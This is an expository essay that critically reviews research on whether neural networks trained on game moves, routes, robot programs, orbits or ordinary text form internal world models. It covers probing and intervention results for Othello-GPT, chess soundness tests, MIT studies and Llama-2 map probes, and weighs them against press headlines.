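A linear probe fails here for a simple algebraic reason. Let *s* be +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for one of the opponent's, and let *t* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when *s* × *t* = +1 and white when *s* × *t* = −1. Suppose a linear probe computes *as* + *bt* + *c*, which should be positive for black and negative for white. The two black cases require *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0, which imply *c* > 0. The two white cases require *a* − *b* + *c* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0, which imply *c* < 0, so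 no weights can satisfy all four conditions. A small nonlinear probe can combine *s* and *t* correctly, and Nanda suspects that the original probe had learned to do so.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes reached at most 75.0% accuracy with the labels black, white and empty, and 99.6% with mine, yours and empty. Their baseline, a probe of an untrained network, scored only 34% to 37%. Always guessing the most likely state of each square at that point in the game would score 61.8%, so the baseline probe was probably fitted badly, which makes the comparison less useful. The linear probes of Li and colleagues, which used the black and white labels, were about 73% accurate on an untrained network.

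The new labels also simplified the edits. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the mover's own, Nanda and colleagues added a single vector to the activations at each layer, in the probe's "mine" direction. This gave 0.10 errors per test, about the same as the step-by-step method. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc, with 0.02 errors compared with 2.73 without the edit. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also edited the network's representation of the board linearly and found that the edits influenced the next move at certain layers, about halfway through the network.

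This strengthened the case because a linear probe has little capacity to calculate the state of the board. Whether a square is occupied depends only on whether its name appears in the list of moves, but the color of its disc has to be calculated, and the network must have done most of that calculation. Mitchell and some collaborators tried to disprove the result, failed, and were impressed. Nanda himself judged that it "(slightly)" strengthened the evidence that such networks can learn a model of the world.

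Together, these experiments show that Othello-GPT represents the current board and that its choice of moves depends on that representation. This is causal use on the ladder of claims set out earlier, a rung that few of the results behind public announcements about world models reach.

The network's internal board does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the network often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than it had a fully correct board. A cruder method may be enough by then, because the few squares still empty are more likely to be legal moves. The internal board still mattered, since editing it after move 30 reduced the errors from 1.988 to 0.112. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the probability the network gives to illegal moves grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58.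 The network's top choice can still be legal almost every time, but late in the game the network distinguishes legal from illegal moves less well than the 0.01% figure suggests.

### A bag of heuristics

In mid-2024, a group of students in a training programme led by Nanda studied how the network works out the board. They conjectured that it combines many small rules, each tied to particular squares, rather than using a single compact procedure. The title of their post called this a "bag of heuristics". One unit, for example, roughly implements this rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. The rule is often right but sometimes wrong. For instance, it marks D4 as that player's even if D4 is empty, and other rules then have to outweigh the mistake.

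Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched for such rules automatically. A short decision tree about the state of the board predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 units in the sixth of the network's eight layers well (R² above 0.7). They also switched off the units that responded to one pattern of discs that makes a given move legal. For squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell to less than a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. This tenfold difference supports the rules, but the move usually remained fairly probable, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other mechanisms they missed.

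Mitchell argues that a world model should be causal, abstract and efficient to use. She grants that Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board is causal, but sees no evidence that it is abstract or efficient. In Mitchell's view, the network is closer to Ptolemy's epicycles than to an orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, and would fail with a change as simple as a 10-by-10 board.

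The larger board is a harsh test because the network's vocabulary does not include the 36 additional moves, so it could not receive such a game as input. A fairer test would train the network briefly on the larger board and measure how much faster it learned than a new network. But Mitchell's underlying point still holds. A person who learns how discs change color can apply the rule anywhere on the board, whereas a rule about A4, B4 and C4 is of no use in another row.

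The phrase "bag of heuristics" can also mislead readers in the other direction, into thinking that the network has no model of the board. The students were explaining how the board gets into the activations, and Singh and colleagues describe a two-step procedure in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. The network's structure also helps explain why it uses many heuristics. A programmer would update the board after every move, but, as Nanda points out, this kind of network has a fixed number of layers and cannot feed a finished board back in to calculate the next one. It has to work out up to 59 moves' worth of changes in a few steps.

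### Why Othello is an easy case

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes Othello as a deterministic process, in which a fixed rule turns the moves so far into a board. The network's input therefore determines the whole state of its world, which in turn determines the legal moves. Text does not determine the state of the world it describes in this way. A sentence about a cup behind a box leaves nearly everything else about the room unspecified, and it may be false.

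Nanda also argues that a language model has less room for a world model than the Othello network does. Representing the board takes two directions for each of 64 squares, or 128 of the 512 available dimensions, which is practical for a network with only one task. A language model needs its capacity for many tasks and can often use a simpler method. To move a chess piece, for example, it can look up the last square that the text gave for that piece. Nanda thinks language models do sometimes form world models, when the benefit is large enough, but calls this an empirical question that can't be answered by studying Othello. Li and colleagues were similarly cautious and left natural language to future work.

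### Seven models that resemble one another

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven larger or differently designed models, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They call their results considerably stronger evidence than those of the earlier studies. With the full set of random games, all seven models chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time, so the ability to make legal moves does not depend on one design. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Yuan and Søgaard attribute this to the difficulty of planning ahead, but finding a legal second move requires no strategy. A network that tracks the board accurately should find the second move nearly as well as the first.

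Yuan and Søgaard's new evidence for a world model comes from comparing networks. They gave two models the same games, recorded the final-layer activations *F₁* and *F₂*, and looked for a linear map *W* that makes *WF₁* as close as possible to *F₂*. They then measured the similarity of the matched activations, where 100% means they point in the same direction. The scores ranged from 69.2% to 97.2%.

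These scores are a weaker test than decoding the board with a probe. A probe compares a network's activations with the true board, while this method compares one network with another and doesn't use the board. Both networks receive the same list of moves, so they could resemble each other just because both record the latest move and the length of the game. Yuan and Søgaard report no comparison with untrained networks and no interventions.

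The argument is weaker still because, according to a footnote, the models in this comparison had trained on only 20,000 games. At that stage, the versions trained on random games chose illegal moves between 26.8% and 37.8% of the time. The highest similarity, 97.2%, was between Bart and Mistral, whose error rates were 31.7% and 34.4%, so two networks can evidently score as highly similar when neither has learned the rules. That score also came from the version of the method that lacks information about which activations belong to the same position. With that information, which should help, the same pair scored 79.1%.

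Yuan and Søgaard also show that the square whose internal code most resembles that of the predicted move tends to be next to it on the board. This is a sign of spatial structure, but they give only a few examples, and neighboring squares tend to become playable at similar times in any case.

### Opponents that search for mistakes

A network can have a low error rate on ordinary games and still fail in some positions. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, looked for such positions in chess. They call a network sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves, so a single illegal choice is enough to disprove soundness.

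The researchers trained 24 networks on six collections of games, using four training methods. An automatic opponent then played White against each network from 1,000 openings, always making legal moves, and won as soon as the network made an illegal one. They tried five opponents, which chose their moves in different ways. The table gives the opponents' success rates against two networks trained in the ordinary way, by predicting the next word of the move list. One learned from 10 million random games and the other from 16 million human games on the website Lichess.

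| How the opponent chooses a legal move | Random games | Human games | Human games, after 60 random opening moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an illegal reply as probable as possible | 97.2% | about 39% | 86.4% |
| At random | 67.3% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| Makes a board probe as wrong as possible | 54.1% | about 6% | 24.5% |
| Takes the move the network finds least probable | 51.6% | about 7% | 37.4% |
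| Takes the move the network finds most probable | 17.2% | 28.7% | 35.1% |

None of the 24 networks was sound, although those trained on the largest collections made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games. Small error rates add up over a game, but at 99.75% per move, a network would get through 70 moves without a mistake about 84% of the time (0.9975⁷⁰ ≈ 0.84). That is a failure rate of about 16%, far below the 97.2% against the strongest opponent, so that opponent was finding real weaknesses. Some of the failures, however, occurred because many networks became unreliable once a game ran past 150 moves, the longest in their training data.

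The network trained on human games looked much safer until it was tested on games that began with random moves. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that such a network steers play back towards familiar positions, which hides what it has not learned. Human text also records people's choices, so a language model could look reliable for the same reason. The championship version of Othello-GPT has a related weakness. According to Cao and colleagues' summary of work by Vafa and colleagues, it can treat the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it.

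Balogh and Jelasity also report that the boards their probes recovered had no causal role in most of the networks. When the probe-based opponent forced a network trained on one of the largest collections into an illegal move, that move would have been legal on the probe's board in at most 19.3% of cases. The probe could therefore usually recover the correct position even when the network broke the rules.

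But this does not contradict the Othello edits, and "no causal role" is too strong. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, where the network has already mostly chosen its move. They did not edit the board at the middle layers, where the edits to Othello-GPT succeeded. Their other evidence is that the changes that would most improve the probe and those that would most improve the next move point in almost unrelated directions. At the last layer, that could be true even of a network that had used the board in earlier layers.

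### The part of the claim that survives

Ng was right that a network can do more than copy the statistics of its training data. By learning to predict the next item in a list of moves, Othello-GPT formed a model of the board, which it uses to make its predictions. The edits are evidence against the view that this kind of training can produce only surface correlations.

The experiments do not show that Ng's sentence holds for "LLMs" in general, because they concern one network with a vocabulary of 60 squares. Scientific American compares the network to a human player who keeps the board in the "mind's eye." There is evidence that the network keeps track of the board, but not that it calculates the board the way a person does. To extend the finding to a chatbot, researchers would have to name the part of the world in question, find its state in the chatbot's activations, and show that changing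 those activations changes the answers as predicted.

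## Three MIT announcements that point in opposite directions

MIT publicised three studies that looked for internal models of an environment in networks trained on robot programs, taxi routes and planetary orbits. In August 2024, MIT News announced that language models "develop their own understanding of reality". In November, it announced that generative AI "doesn't have a coherent understanding of the world". In August 2025, it asked whether large language models can figure out the real world, and answered "not so much" for the examples in the study.

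The studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. In the main experiments of all three, the researchers trained networks from scratch on one narrow kind of data. Each study set a different standard for having a model of the environment. The first tested whether a probe could recover the state from the activations, the second whether the network behaved the same way after different histories that lead to the same state, and the third whether it relied on the state when learning a new task. A network can meet the first standard without meeting the other two.

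### The robot programs

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) used Karel, a teaching language for steering a simulated robot around a flat grid. Their grids had 8 by 8 squares, some containing obstacles or markers. The robot could move forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. The programs had no loops or conditions, so the robot carried out the instructions in order.

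They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions (MIT News reported over a million puzzles) and ran each one on five random starting grids. Each training text listed the five starting grids and the five resulting grids, followed by the program, but left out the intermediate grids. A transformer with 350 million parameters learned to predict the next item in these texts. Given new pairs of grids, it wrote a program that produced all five results 92.4% of the time.

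Jin and Rinard then trained probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle, at each step of the program the network was writing. They scored the probes by the geometric mean of the three accuracies. A linear probe reached 63.2%, a probe with one hidden layer 79.1%, and a probe with two hidden layers 82.3%. In the second half of training, these scores rose closely in step with the share of correct programs.

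A high score is not always meaningful. At one early stage, the network answered every request with the same program, nine instructions to pick up a marker, so the robot never moved and its state was easy to predict. The final scores are less likely to come from recall of the training data. The network had never received the result of a program with fewer than six instructions, but the strongest probe found the robot's position after five instructions 74.9% of the time.

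The probes could also predict states that depended on instructions the network had not yet written. Jin and Rinard compared the probes with a baseline that assumes the robot will stay in its true current state.

| State to predict | Probe with two hidden layers | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 82.3% | 100% |
| One step ahead | 79.2% | 83.9% |
| Two steps ahead | 77.3% | 75.6% |

The probe was less accurate than this simple baseline one step ahead and only slightly more accurate two steps ahead. But the baseline started from the exact current state. A probe that just repeated its own imperfect reading of the current state would be right only about 69% of the time one step ahead (0.823 × 0.839), so the activations do seem to contain information about what comes next. But some of that information may come straight from the input, because the resulting grids show where the robot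 ends up, and the programs are so short that the end is never far away.

### Reversing the meaning of the instructions

The activations might contain only a record of the instructions, which the probe then learns to carry out. Random labels of the type Hewitt and Liang proposed can't test this, because random states would not follow from any program. Jin and Rinard devised a different control:

1. Keep the programs that the network wrote and the activations recorded while it wrote them.
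2. Run the programs again with "turn left" and "turn right" swapped, which gives a new series of robot states.
3. Train a new probe to predict the new states from the old activations.

If the activations only recorded the instructions, the new probe should do as well as the original, because swapped instructions are no harder to carry out. In a second version of the control, Jin and Rinard changed the meaning of all five instructions.

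| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

MIT News called this a "Bizarro World" in which "up" meant "down", and wrote that the new probe was "unable to interpret" the network. But the language has no instructions for up or down, and the strongest probe lost only 1.7 points when left and right were swapped.

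Such a small drop is hard to interpret. Jin and Rinard point out that, when no obstacles are in the way, swapping left and right only mirrors the robot's path, so a flexible probe could work out the new states from the original ones. But a small drop is also likely if the activations mostly recorded the instructions. The larger drop with all five meanings changed is more persuasive, although that version is harder for any probe because there is more to keep track of. Four of its instructions turn the robot and the fifth moves it, whereas the two marker instructions in the original language leave the robot's position and direction alone.

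The resulting grids may also have favored the original probe, because they follow from the original meanings. In an appendix, Jin and Rinard blanked out these grids and had the network process ready-made programs. For the robot's state after the instructions so far, swapping left and right had lowered the linear probe's score by 4.5 points and the strongest probe's by 1.7. With the grids blank, it lowered them by only 0.7 and 0.1. Changing all five meanings still lowered them by 9.1 and 4.8 points. Much of the original difference could therefore have come from the grids, although the network had never trained on blank grids, so its activations may have been less orderly in this test.

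Jin and Rinard draw a narrower conclusion than the headline does. They set out to refute the hypothesis that language models trained only to predict the next item do not represent what programs mean. One counterexample is enough to refute it, but showing that language models in general develop an understanding of reality would take far more evidence. Rinard told MIT News that it was still an open question whether the network uses its model of the grid, and that "our experiments are not designed to answer this next question". The experiment never changed the network's activations, so it supports only the claim that the robot's state can be decoded from them. The Othello experiments went further and showed that the Othello network causally uses its representation of the board.

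### From accurate predictions to a correct map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested behavior instead of activations. They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One transformer trained on the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi trips, a second on such routes with simulated traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets.

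All three networks scored very well on the usual measures. For new pairs of start and destination, their top-ranked next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid. The first network found the shortest route 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues proved that a network whose predictions were perfect, allowing exactly the legal next steps after every possible history, would also allow exactly the legal routes. But a network can have nearly perfect predictions and no model at all. Their example is a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs and a program picks columns at random, without looking at the board. Its move is certain to be legal unless some column is full. Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of possible boards with no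 full column is

(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%.

According to MIT, the researchers found that a transformer could predict Connect 4 moves "nearly every time without understanding any of the rules". The example was a hypothetical program that guesses, not a transformer. The program is almost always right about the next move, though it has no information about the board.

Two boards may allow the same next moves and differ only in what becomes possible many moves later. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. They counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave every step a probability above 1%. The compression test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The distinction test uses two routes that lead to different states. It takes continuations that are valid after one route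 but not the other, and checks whether the network accepts them only after the first.

They also introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one and let the network continue.

| Training data | Linear probe finds the intersection | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes: no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
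|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Routes with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The first two networks failed badly. Their training texts contained only efficient routes, so a single forced wrong turn created a sequence of turns unlike any they had trained on. The third network had trained on wandering routes, and it still worked even when half its turns were replaced.

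MIT nevertheless wrote that the detours "caused all the navigation models to fail". The release also quoted Vafa as saying that closing 1% of streets reduced accuracy to 67%. That is close to the results for the network trained on shortest routes, which scored 69% with random detours and 66% when the replacement was the legal turn it rated least likely. The network trained on random walks stayed at 99% or better in both cases. The researchers also overruled individual turns rather than closing streets.

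These failures were hard to foresee from the probe accuracies of 91% and 92%. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) found a similar mismatch in language models fine-tuned to plan how to stack blocks. On unfamiliar problems with six to ten blocks, linear probes could still identify valid actions from the activations, but the models trained on random walks became worse at giving valid actions higher probabilities than invalid ones. Random walks generalized worst of the training data in that study, possibly because they differed most from the test problems. The Manhattan result therefore doesn't show that random training data are better in general. It matters more whether the training data resemble the test situations.

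The compression test is also very strict. For each pair of routes, Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 complete continuations, and the pair failed if the network rejected any step of any continuation. A turn with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other could be enough to fail the pair. When they lowered the probability threshold for accepting a step from 1% to 0.01%, the compression score of the network trained on random walks rose from 0.46 to 0.79 in that set of tests, while its distinction recall fell only from 1.00 to 0.97. At 0.0001%, compression reached 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11. They conclude that every network had an incoherent model of Manhattan at every threshold, but "imperfect" would better describe this network's result at 0.01%.

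### How much of the strange map came from the mapmaking

The best-known result of the study is a picture of Manhattan in which impossible streets fly over the real ones. MIT described it as an imagined New York with hundreds of extra streets. The network had not drawn a map, however. It produced 6,400 lists of directions, and an algorithm turned them into streets as follows:

1. Place all the real intersections at their true positions.
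2. Follow each list of directions from its start. If a turn is legal, add the real street.
3. If no street leaves the intersection in that direction, add a false one. It must end at an intersection within half a mile, and the algorithm picks the end point from which the rest of the list can be followed for longest.
4. Give up on the list if the intersection already has four streets leaving it, or if the route ends in the wrong place.

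So the illegal direction comes from the network, but the algorithm determines where the false street goes. A false street added because of one error looks as solid on the map as a real street that appears in thousands of routes. The algorithm also failed to reconstruct 1,987 of the 6,400 lists. When it allowed up to eight streets per intersection, it failed on 1,491, so the map depends partly on settings like this limit.

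To control for isolated errors, Vafa and colleagues took correct routes, changed one direction in 20% of them to match the network's share of invalid routes, and ran the same algorithm. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, which is good evidence that the network's errors are not isolated slips in otherwise correct routes. But the comparison also exaggerates the visual contrast. The algorithm can usually repair a single wrong direction by adding a short false street to the next intersection. It may need several long ones if the network keeps making errors after an illegal turn.

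Using random start and destination points also made the map worse. About 80% of routes between those points were valid, compared with more than 95% for pairs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Maps made from the more familiar pairs still contained impossible streets, so the random points don't fully explain the errors.

The picture also fits poorly with the argument that an incoherent map makes a network fragile, because it shows the network trained on random walks, the one that handled detours well.

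That network had also trained on its data only once. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found that performance was still improving after one pass, and they trained new networks on the same random walks for six passes. An ordinary transformer trained this way had a compression score of 0.65 and completed 85% of routes when random detours replaced 75% of its choices. In the original study, the figures were 0.50 and 74%. The networks and test routes differed between the studies, so the improvement can't be attributed to longer training alone.

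Teoh and colleagues also gave the network a second training goal. Besides predicting the next direction, it had to make its next activations predictable from its current activations and that direction. This encourages the network to keep a compact summary of where it is instead of looking back through the entire list of directions. Compression rose to 0.71, success with detours rose to 95%, and the errors on the reconstructed map were sparse and mostly local. Learning a city from lists of directions therefore doesn't inevitably produce impossible streets.

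The original study also had a clear positive result. Vafa and colleagues ran their tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction recall, and at least 96% of its games remained legal at every rate of detours they tried. They concluded that it "recovers the true world model", meaning the rules and positions of Othello. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27 on the same two measures. MIT mentioned the successful network in the text of its release but not in the headline, which was about generative AI.

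### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts well has learned something it can apply elsewhere. A foundation model is a network trained on a large body of data and then adapted to many tasks. They illustrated the question with Kepler, whose ellipses described where the planets would go, and Newton, whose laws also explained other kinds of motion.

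The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted orbits very accurately, even in solar systems it had not trained on. Its mean squared error for predictions one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

Next they fine-tuned the network, which means training it a little further on a new task. The task was to predict the gravitational force on a planet, and they gave it the correct answer for 1% of the points along the orbits of our own solar system. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. In a larger test with thousands of solar systems, they ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. The correct law is

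*F* = *GMm*/*r*²,

where *M* is the star's mass, *m* the planet's mass, *r* the distance between them and *G* a constant. The program found a different formula in each of five samples, and three of them did not contain the distance at all. One was a cosine of a cosine of one of the masses.

Like the map of Manhattan, these formulas are striking and need the same caution. The search program always returns a formula, even when no law fits the predictions well. Vafa and colleagues write that the network behaves "as if" it constructs different laws, which is more careful than saying that it contains them.

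The larger test was also difficult because the force on a light planet can't be worked out from its orbit alone. Dividing the force by the planet's mass *m* gives its acceleration, *GM*/*r*², which doesn't depend on *m*, so a light planet follows practically the same orbit whatever its mass. Vafa and colleagues tried to make up for this by giving the network the force at two points in each test system. For comparison, they also tested a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and it recovered the correct law. This shows that the task is possible for a system given the masses, but the network had to infer them.

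But this objection does not account for the whole result. In the test on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reveal more about both, and the search still returned the wrong law. The orbit network did fail to apply Newton's law after fine-tuning.

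*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were close together. The paper reports that three simple assumptions are enough for transformers to learn the Newtonian model: spatial smoothness, continuity over time, and a focus on recent moments. The length of the history given to the network also controls which model it learns. A long history lets it fit the entire ellipse, as Kepler did, while a short one forces it to work from the current position and velocity. The orbit result therefore applies to one way of building and training a transformer and doesn't establish what transformers in general can learn.

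### Is fine-tuning on little data a fair test?

Vafa and colleagues call their general method an "inductive bias probe", although it does not read a network's activations. An inductive bias is a tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the data leave the answer open. For Othello, the method works like this. Give every board position a random label, 0 or 1. Fine-tune the network on 100 lists of moves with the labels of the boards they lead to. Then collect its predictions for other lists, and repeat with new random labels. Two quantities summarise the outcome:

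respecting the state = P(same prediction | same board)

distinguishing states = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

The published scores are rescaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A network that bases its predictions on the state of the board should score high on both.

The argument for this test is that people adapt foundation models to new tasks, and a good model of an environment is valuable because it allows learning from few examples. The main objection is that a network may represent the state but not use it after brief fine-tuning on arbitrary labels. Results from the same paper support this objection. The table compares a transformer trained on Othello games with an untrained one, after both were fine-tuned on the new tasks.

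| Measure | Untrained transformer | Transformer trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting the state | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Distinguishing states | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Accuracy: which color has more discs | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Accuracy: which half of the board has more black discs | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Accuracy: which color has more discs on the edge | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Training on Othello was useless or harmful by the first two measures, but it helped considerably with real questions about the board. Vafa and colleagues emphasise that, across ten trained and untrained networks, a ratio of the two inductive-bias scores correlates with performance on these questions (0.46 to 0.97, depending on the question). Even so, a poor score does not mean that a network has learned nothing useful about the board.

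The scores also depend on the amount of data, so they do not describe a fixed property of the network. With 500 examples instead of 10, the trained transformer's score for distinguishing states rose from 0.363 to 0.853, while its score for respecting them fell from 0.862 to 0.578. Because more data improved one score and worsened the other, the weakness is not just a shortage of examples.

After fine-tuning, the Othello networks were more likely to give two different boards the same label if those boards allowed the same next moves. A network fine-tuned to report the board often got some discs wrong while still getting the set of legal moves right. Training to predict legal moves seems to favor the features of the board that determine those moves over the full board.

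MIT's release turned this into a claim that such systems "do badly at inferring what the overall arrangement of pieces on the board is". The Othello-GPT experiments in the previous section contradict that as a general rule. A network can represent the arrangement and use it to choose a move, even if fine-tuning for a new task doesn't rely on it.

MIT also misdescribed the simplest experiment, in which an agent steps left or right along a line. The networks' scores fell as the number of positions on the line rose from two to five. MIT wrote that the systems failed as the number of dimensions increased, but the line always had one dimension. It described the five kinds of network in the study as predictive models "actually in use", when they were standard designs that the researchers themselves had trained on the line and on Othello.

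### The evidence about actual large language models

Both negative studies included small tests of commercial or widely used language models. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave eight of them, including GPT-4, puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it judged every sampled further clue the same way after both sets in only 21% of cases. A version of Qwen 1.5 scored highest, at 53%. These inconsistencies were measured on 100 samples of a single kind of puzzle.

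MIT's release on the study covered only New York and the two board games. Yet according to its subheading, as shown on MIT EECS's page *Keyon Vafa*, "even the best-performing large language models" lack a true model of the world. The release left out the seating puzzle, which was the only direct evidence about such models.

In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on five simulated solar systems. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at about ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. The problem was solvable because the masses within one solar system do not change, so the rule reduces to *F* = *c*/*r*² with one unknown constant. Most predictions were poor. The models failed to spot the inverse-square pattern in unlabelled numbers, but this does not show that they don't know Newton's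 law or can't apply it when asked about gravity.

Vafa described the research aim cautiously in MIT's release: "we're not asking are they capable, or can they, or will they", only whether they had done it so far. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* carried the headline that AI models "are not ready to make scientific discoveries". Neither a transformer trained on simulated orbits nor a guessing task with five solar systems can establish that. Like the headline about language models understanding reality, it generalises from a few specialised networks to AI as a whole.

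## Maps and plausible events read out of language models

The main experiments in the previous sections used networks trained on game moves, routes, robot programs or orbits. Two widely publicised studies instead examined ordinary language models, trained on general text. One produced a map of the world from the activations of Meta's Llama-2. The other looked inside the models for a difference between possible and impossible events.

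### A world map fitted to Llama-2

On 4 October 2023, Wes Gurnee posted a thread on X announcing a paper he wrote with Max Tegmark. In the thread, reproduced in the blog post *Do language models have an internal world model?* (2023), Gurnee presented evidence for an internal world model "by finding a literal map of the world inside the activations of Llama-2".

The wording of *Language Models Represent Space and Time* became more cautious over time. According to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, its original abstract claimed "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models". The abstract published at a conference claims only "basic ingredients of a world model" (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024). In a preprint of the paper, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) explain that such a map is not a causal model of how the world changes. They "conjecture, but do not show"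 that it forms part of one.

They ran place names through Llama-2 and recorded the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each name. Then they fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude:

*Ŵ* = argmin ‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

Each row of *A* holds the activations for one name, and the matching row of *Y* holds its true coordinates. *W* holds the probe's weights. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places. The published map shows the probe's predictions for names it was not fitted on.

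| Places | Names | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |

Nonlinear probes were hardly better than linear ones, reaching an R² of 0.926 for places around the world with the largest model. Adding a question about the place's coordinates to the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name clearly reduced accuracy. Similar probes for the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines reached an R² of 0.75 to 0.89 with the largest model.

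### Coordinates or country labels?

Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could produce such a map from a network that doesn't encode coordinates. Suppose the activations only record which country a place is in. The probe, which is fitted to true coordinates, could learn one latitude and longitude for each country and put every place at its country's centre. The shape of the map would then come from the probe.

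To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country, US state or New York borough at a time when fitting the probe. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location. Lower is better, and random guessing scores 0.5. For the largest model, leaving out the region raised the average error from 0.071 to 0.164 for countries, from 0.121 to 0.188 for states, and from 0.262 to 0.433, close to guessing, for boroughs. The probe tended to put a missing country in the right direction but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network represents space, and acknowledge that labels for larger regions could also explain it.

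They also found individual "space neurons", whose activity follows location and whose weights point in a similar direction to the probe's. They call these neurons "very strong evidence" that the network uses spatial features. But they only intervened on two space neurons, switching them off one at a time and listing, for each, the ten passages where the network's predictions worsened most. For one neuron, all ten passages were about climate. For the other, the correct next word was "Europe" in five of the ten. These results would also fit a neuron for tropical weather and a neuron for Europe.

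Gurnee and Tegmark ran a better test on a time neuron. Fixing its activity at different values changed the decade that the network predicted for a song, a film and a book. They did not report an equivalent test for location.

### How text can contain a map

The main objection to the map is that places mentioned together tend to be near each other, so word counts already contain rough coordinates. Suppose a railway runs 400 km from Westport to Eastport, and the number of sentences that mention both a town and a given port is 80 at zero distance and halves with every 100 km between them.

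| Town | True position (km) | Sentences with Westport | Sentences with Eastport | Eastport minus Westport | Predicted position (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 10 | −30 | 100 (used for fitting) |
| B | 150 | 28 | 14 | −14 | 153 |
| C | 200 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| D | 300 | 10 | 40 | 30 | 300 (used for fitting) |

A straight line through towns A and D gives

position = 200 + (10/3) × (Eastport count − Westport count).

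This formula places the other two towns within 3 km of their true positions using only counts from sentences. It also reproduces biases in the text. If town A's largest employer had its headquarters in Eastport, and 25 sentences mentioned town A and Eastport together instead of 10, the formula would move town A from 100 km to 150 km.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out the general case. They assume that the probability of two words appearing together is

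*P_ij* = *P_i* *P_j* *C*(distance between *i* and *j*),

where *P_i* and *P_j* are the frequencies of the words and *C* depends only on distance in space or time. For evenly spaced items, they proved that simple word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in older language software, then vary in waves along the map or timeline. Slow waves give the rough position and faster ones add detail, so a linear probe can combine them into a coordinate.

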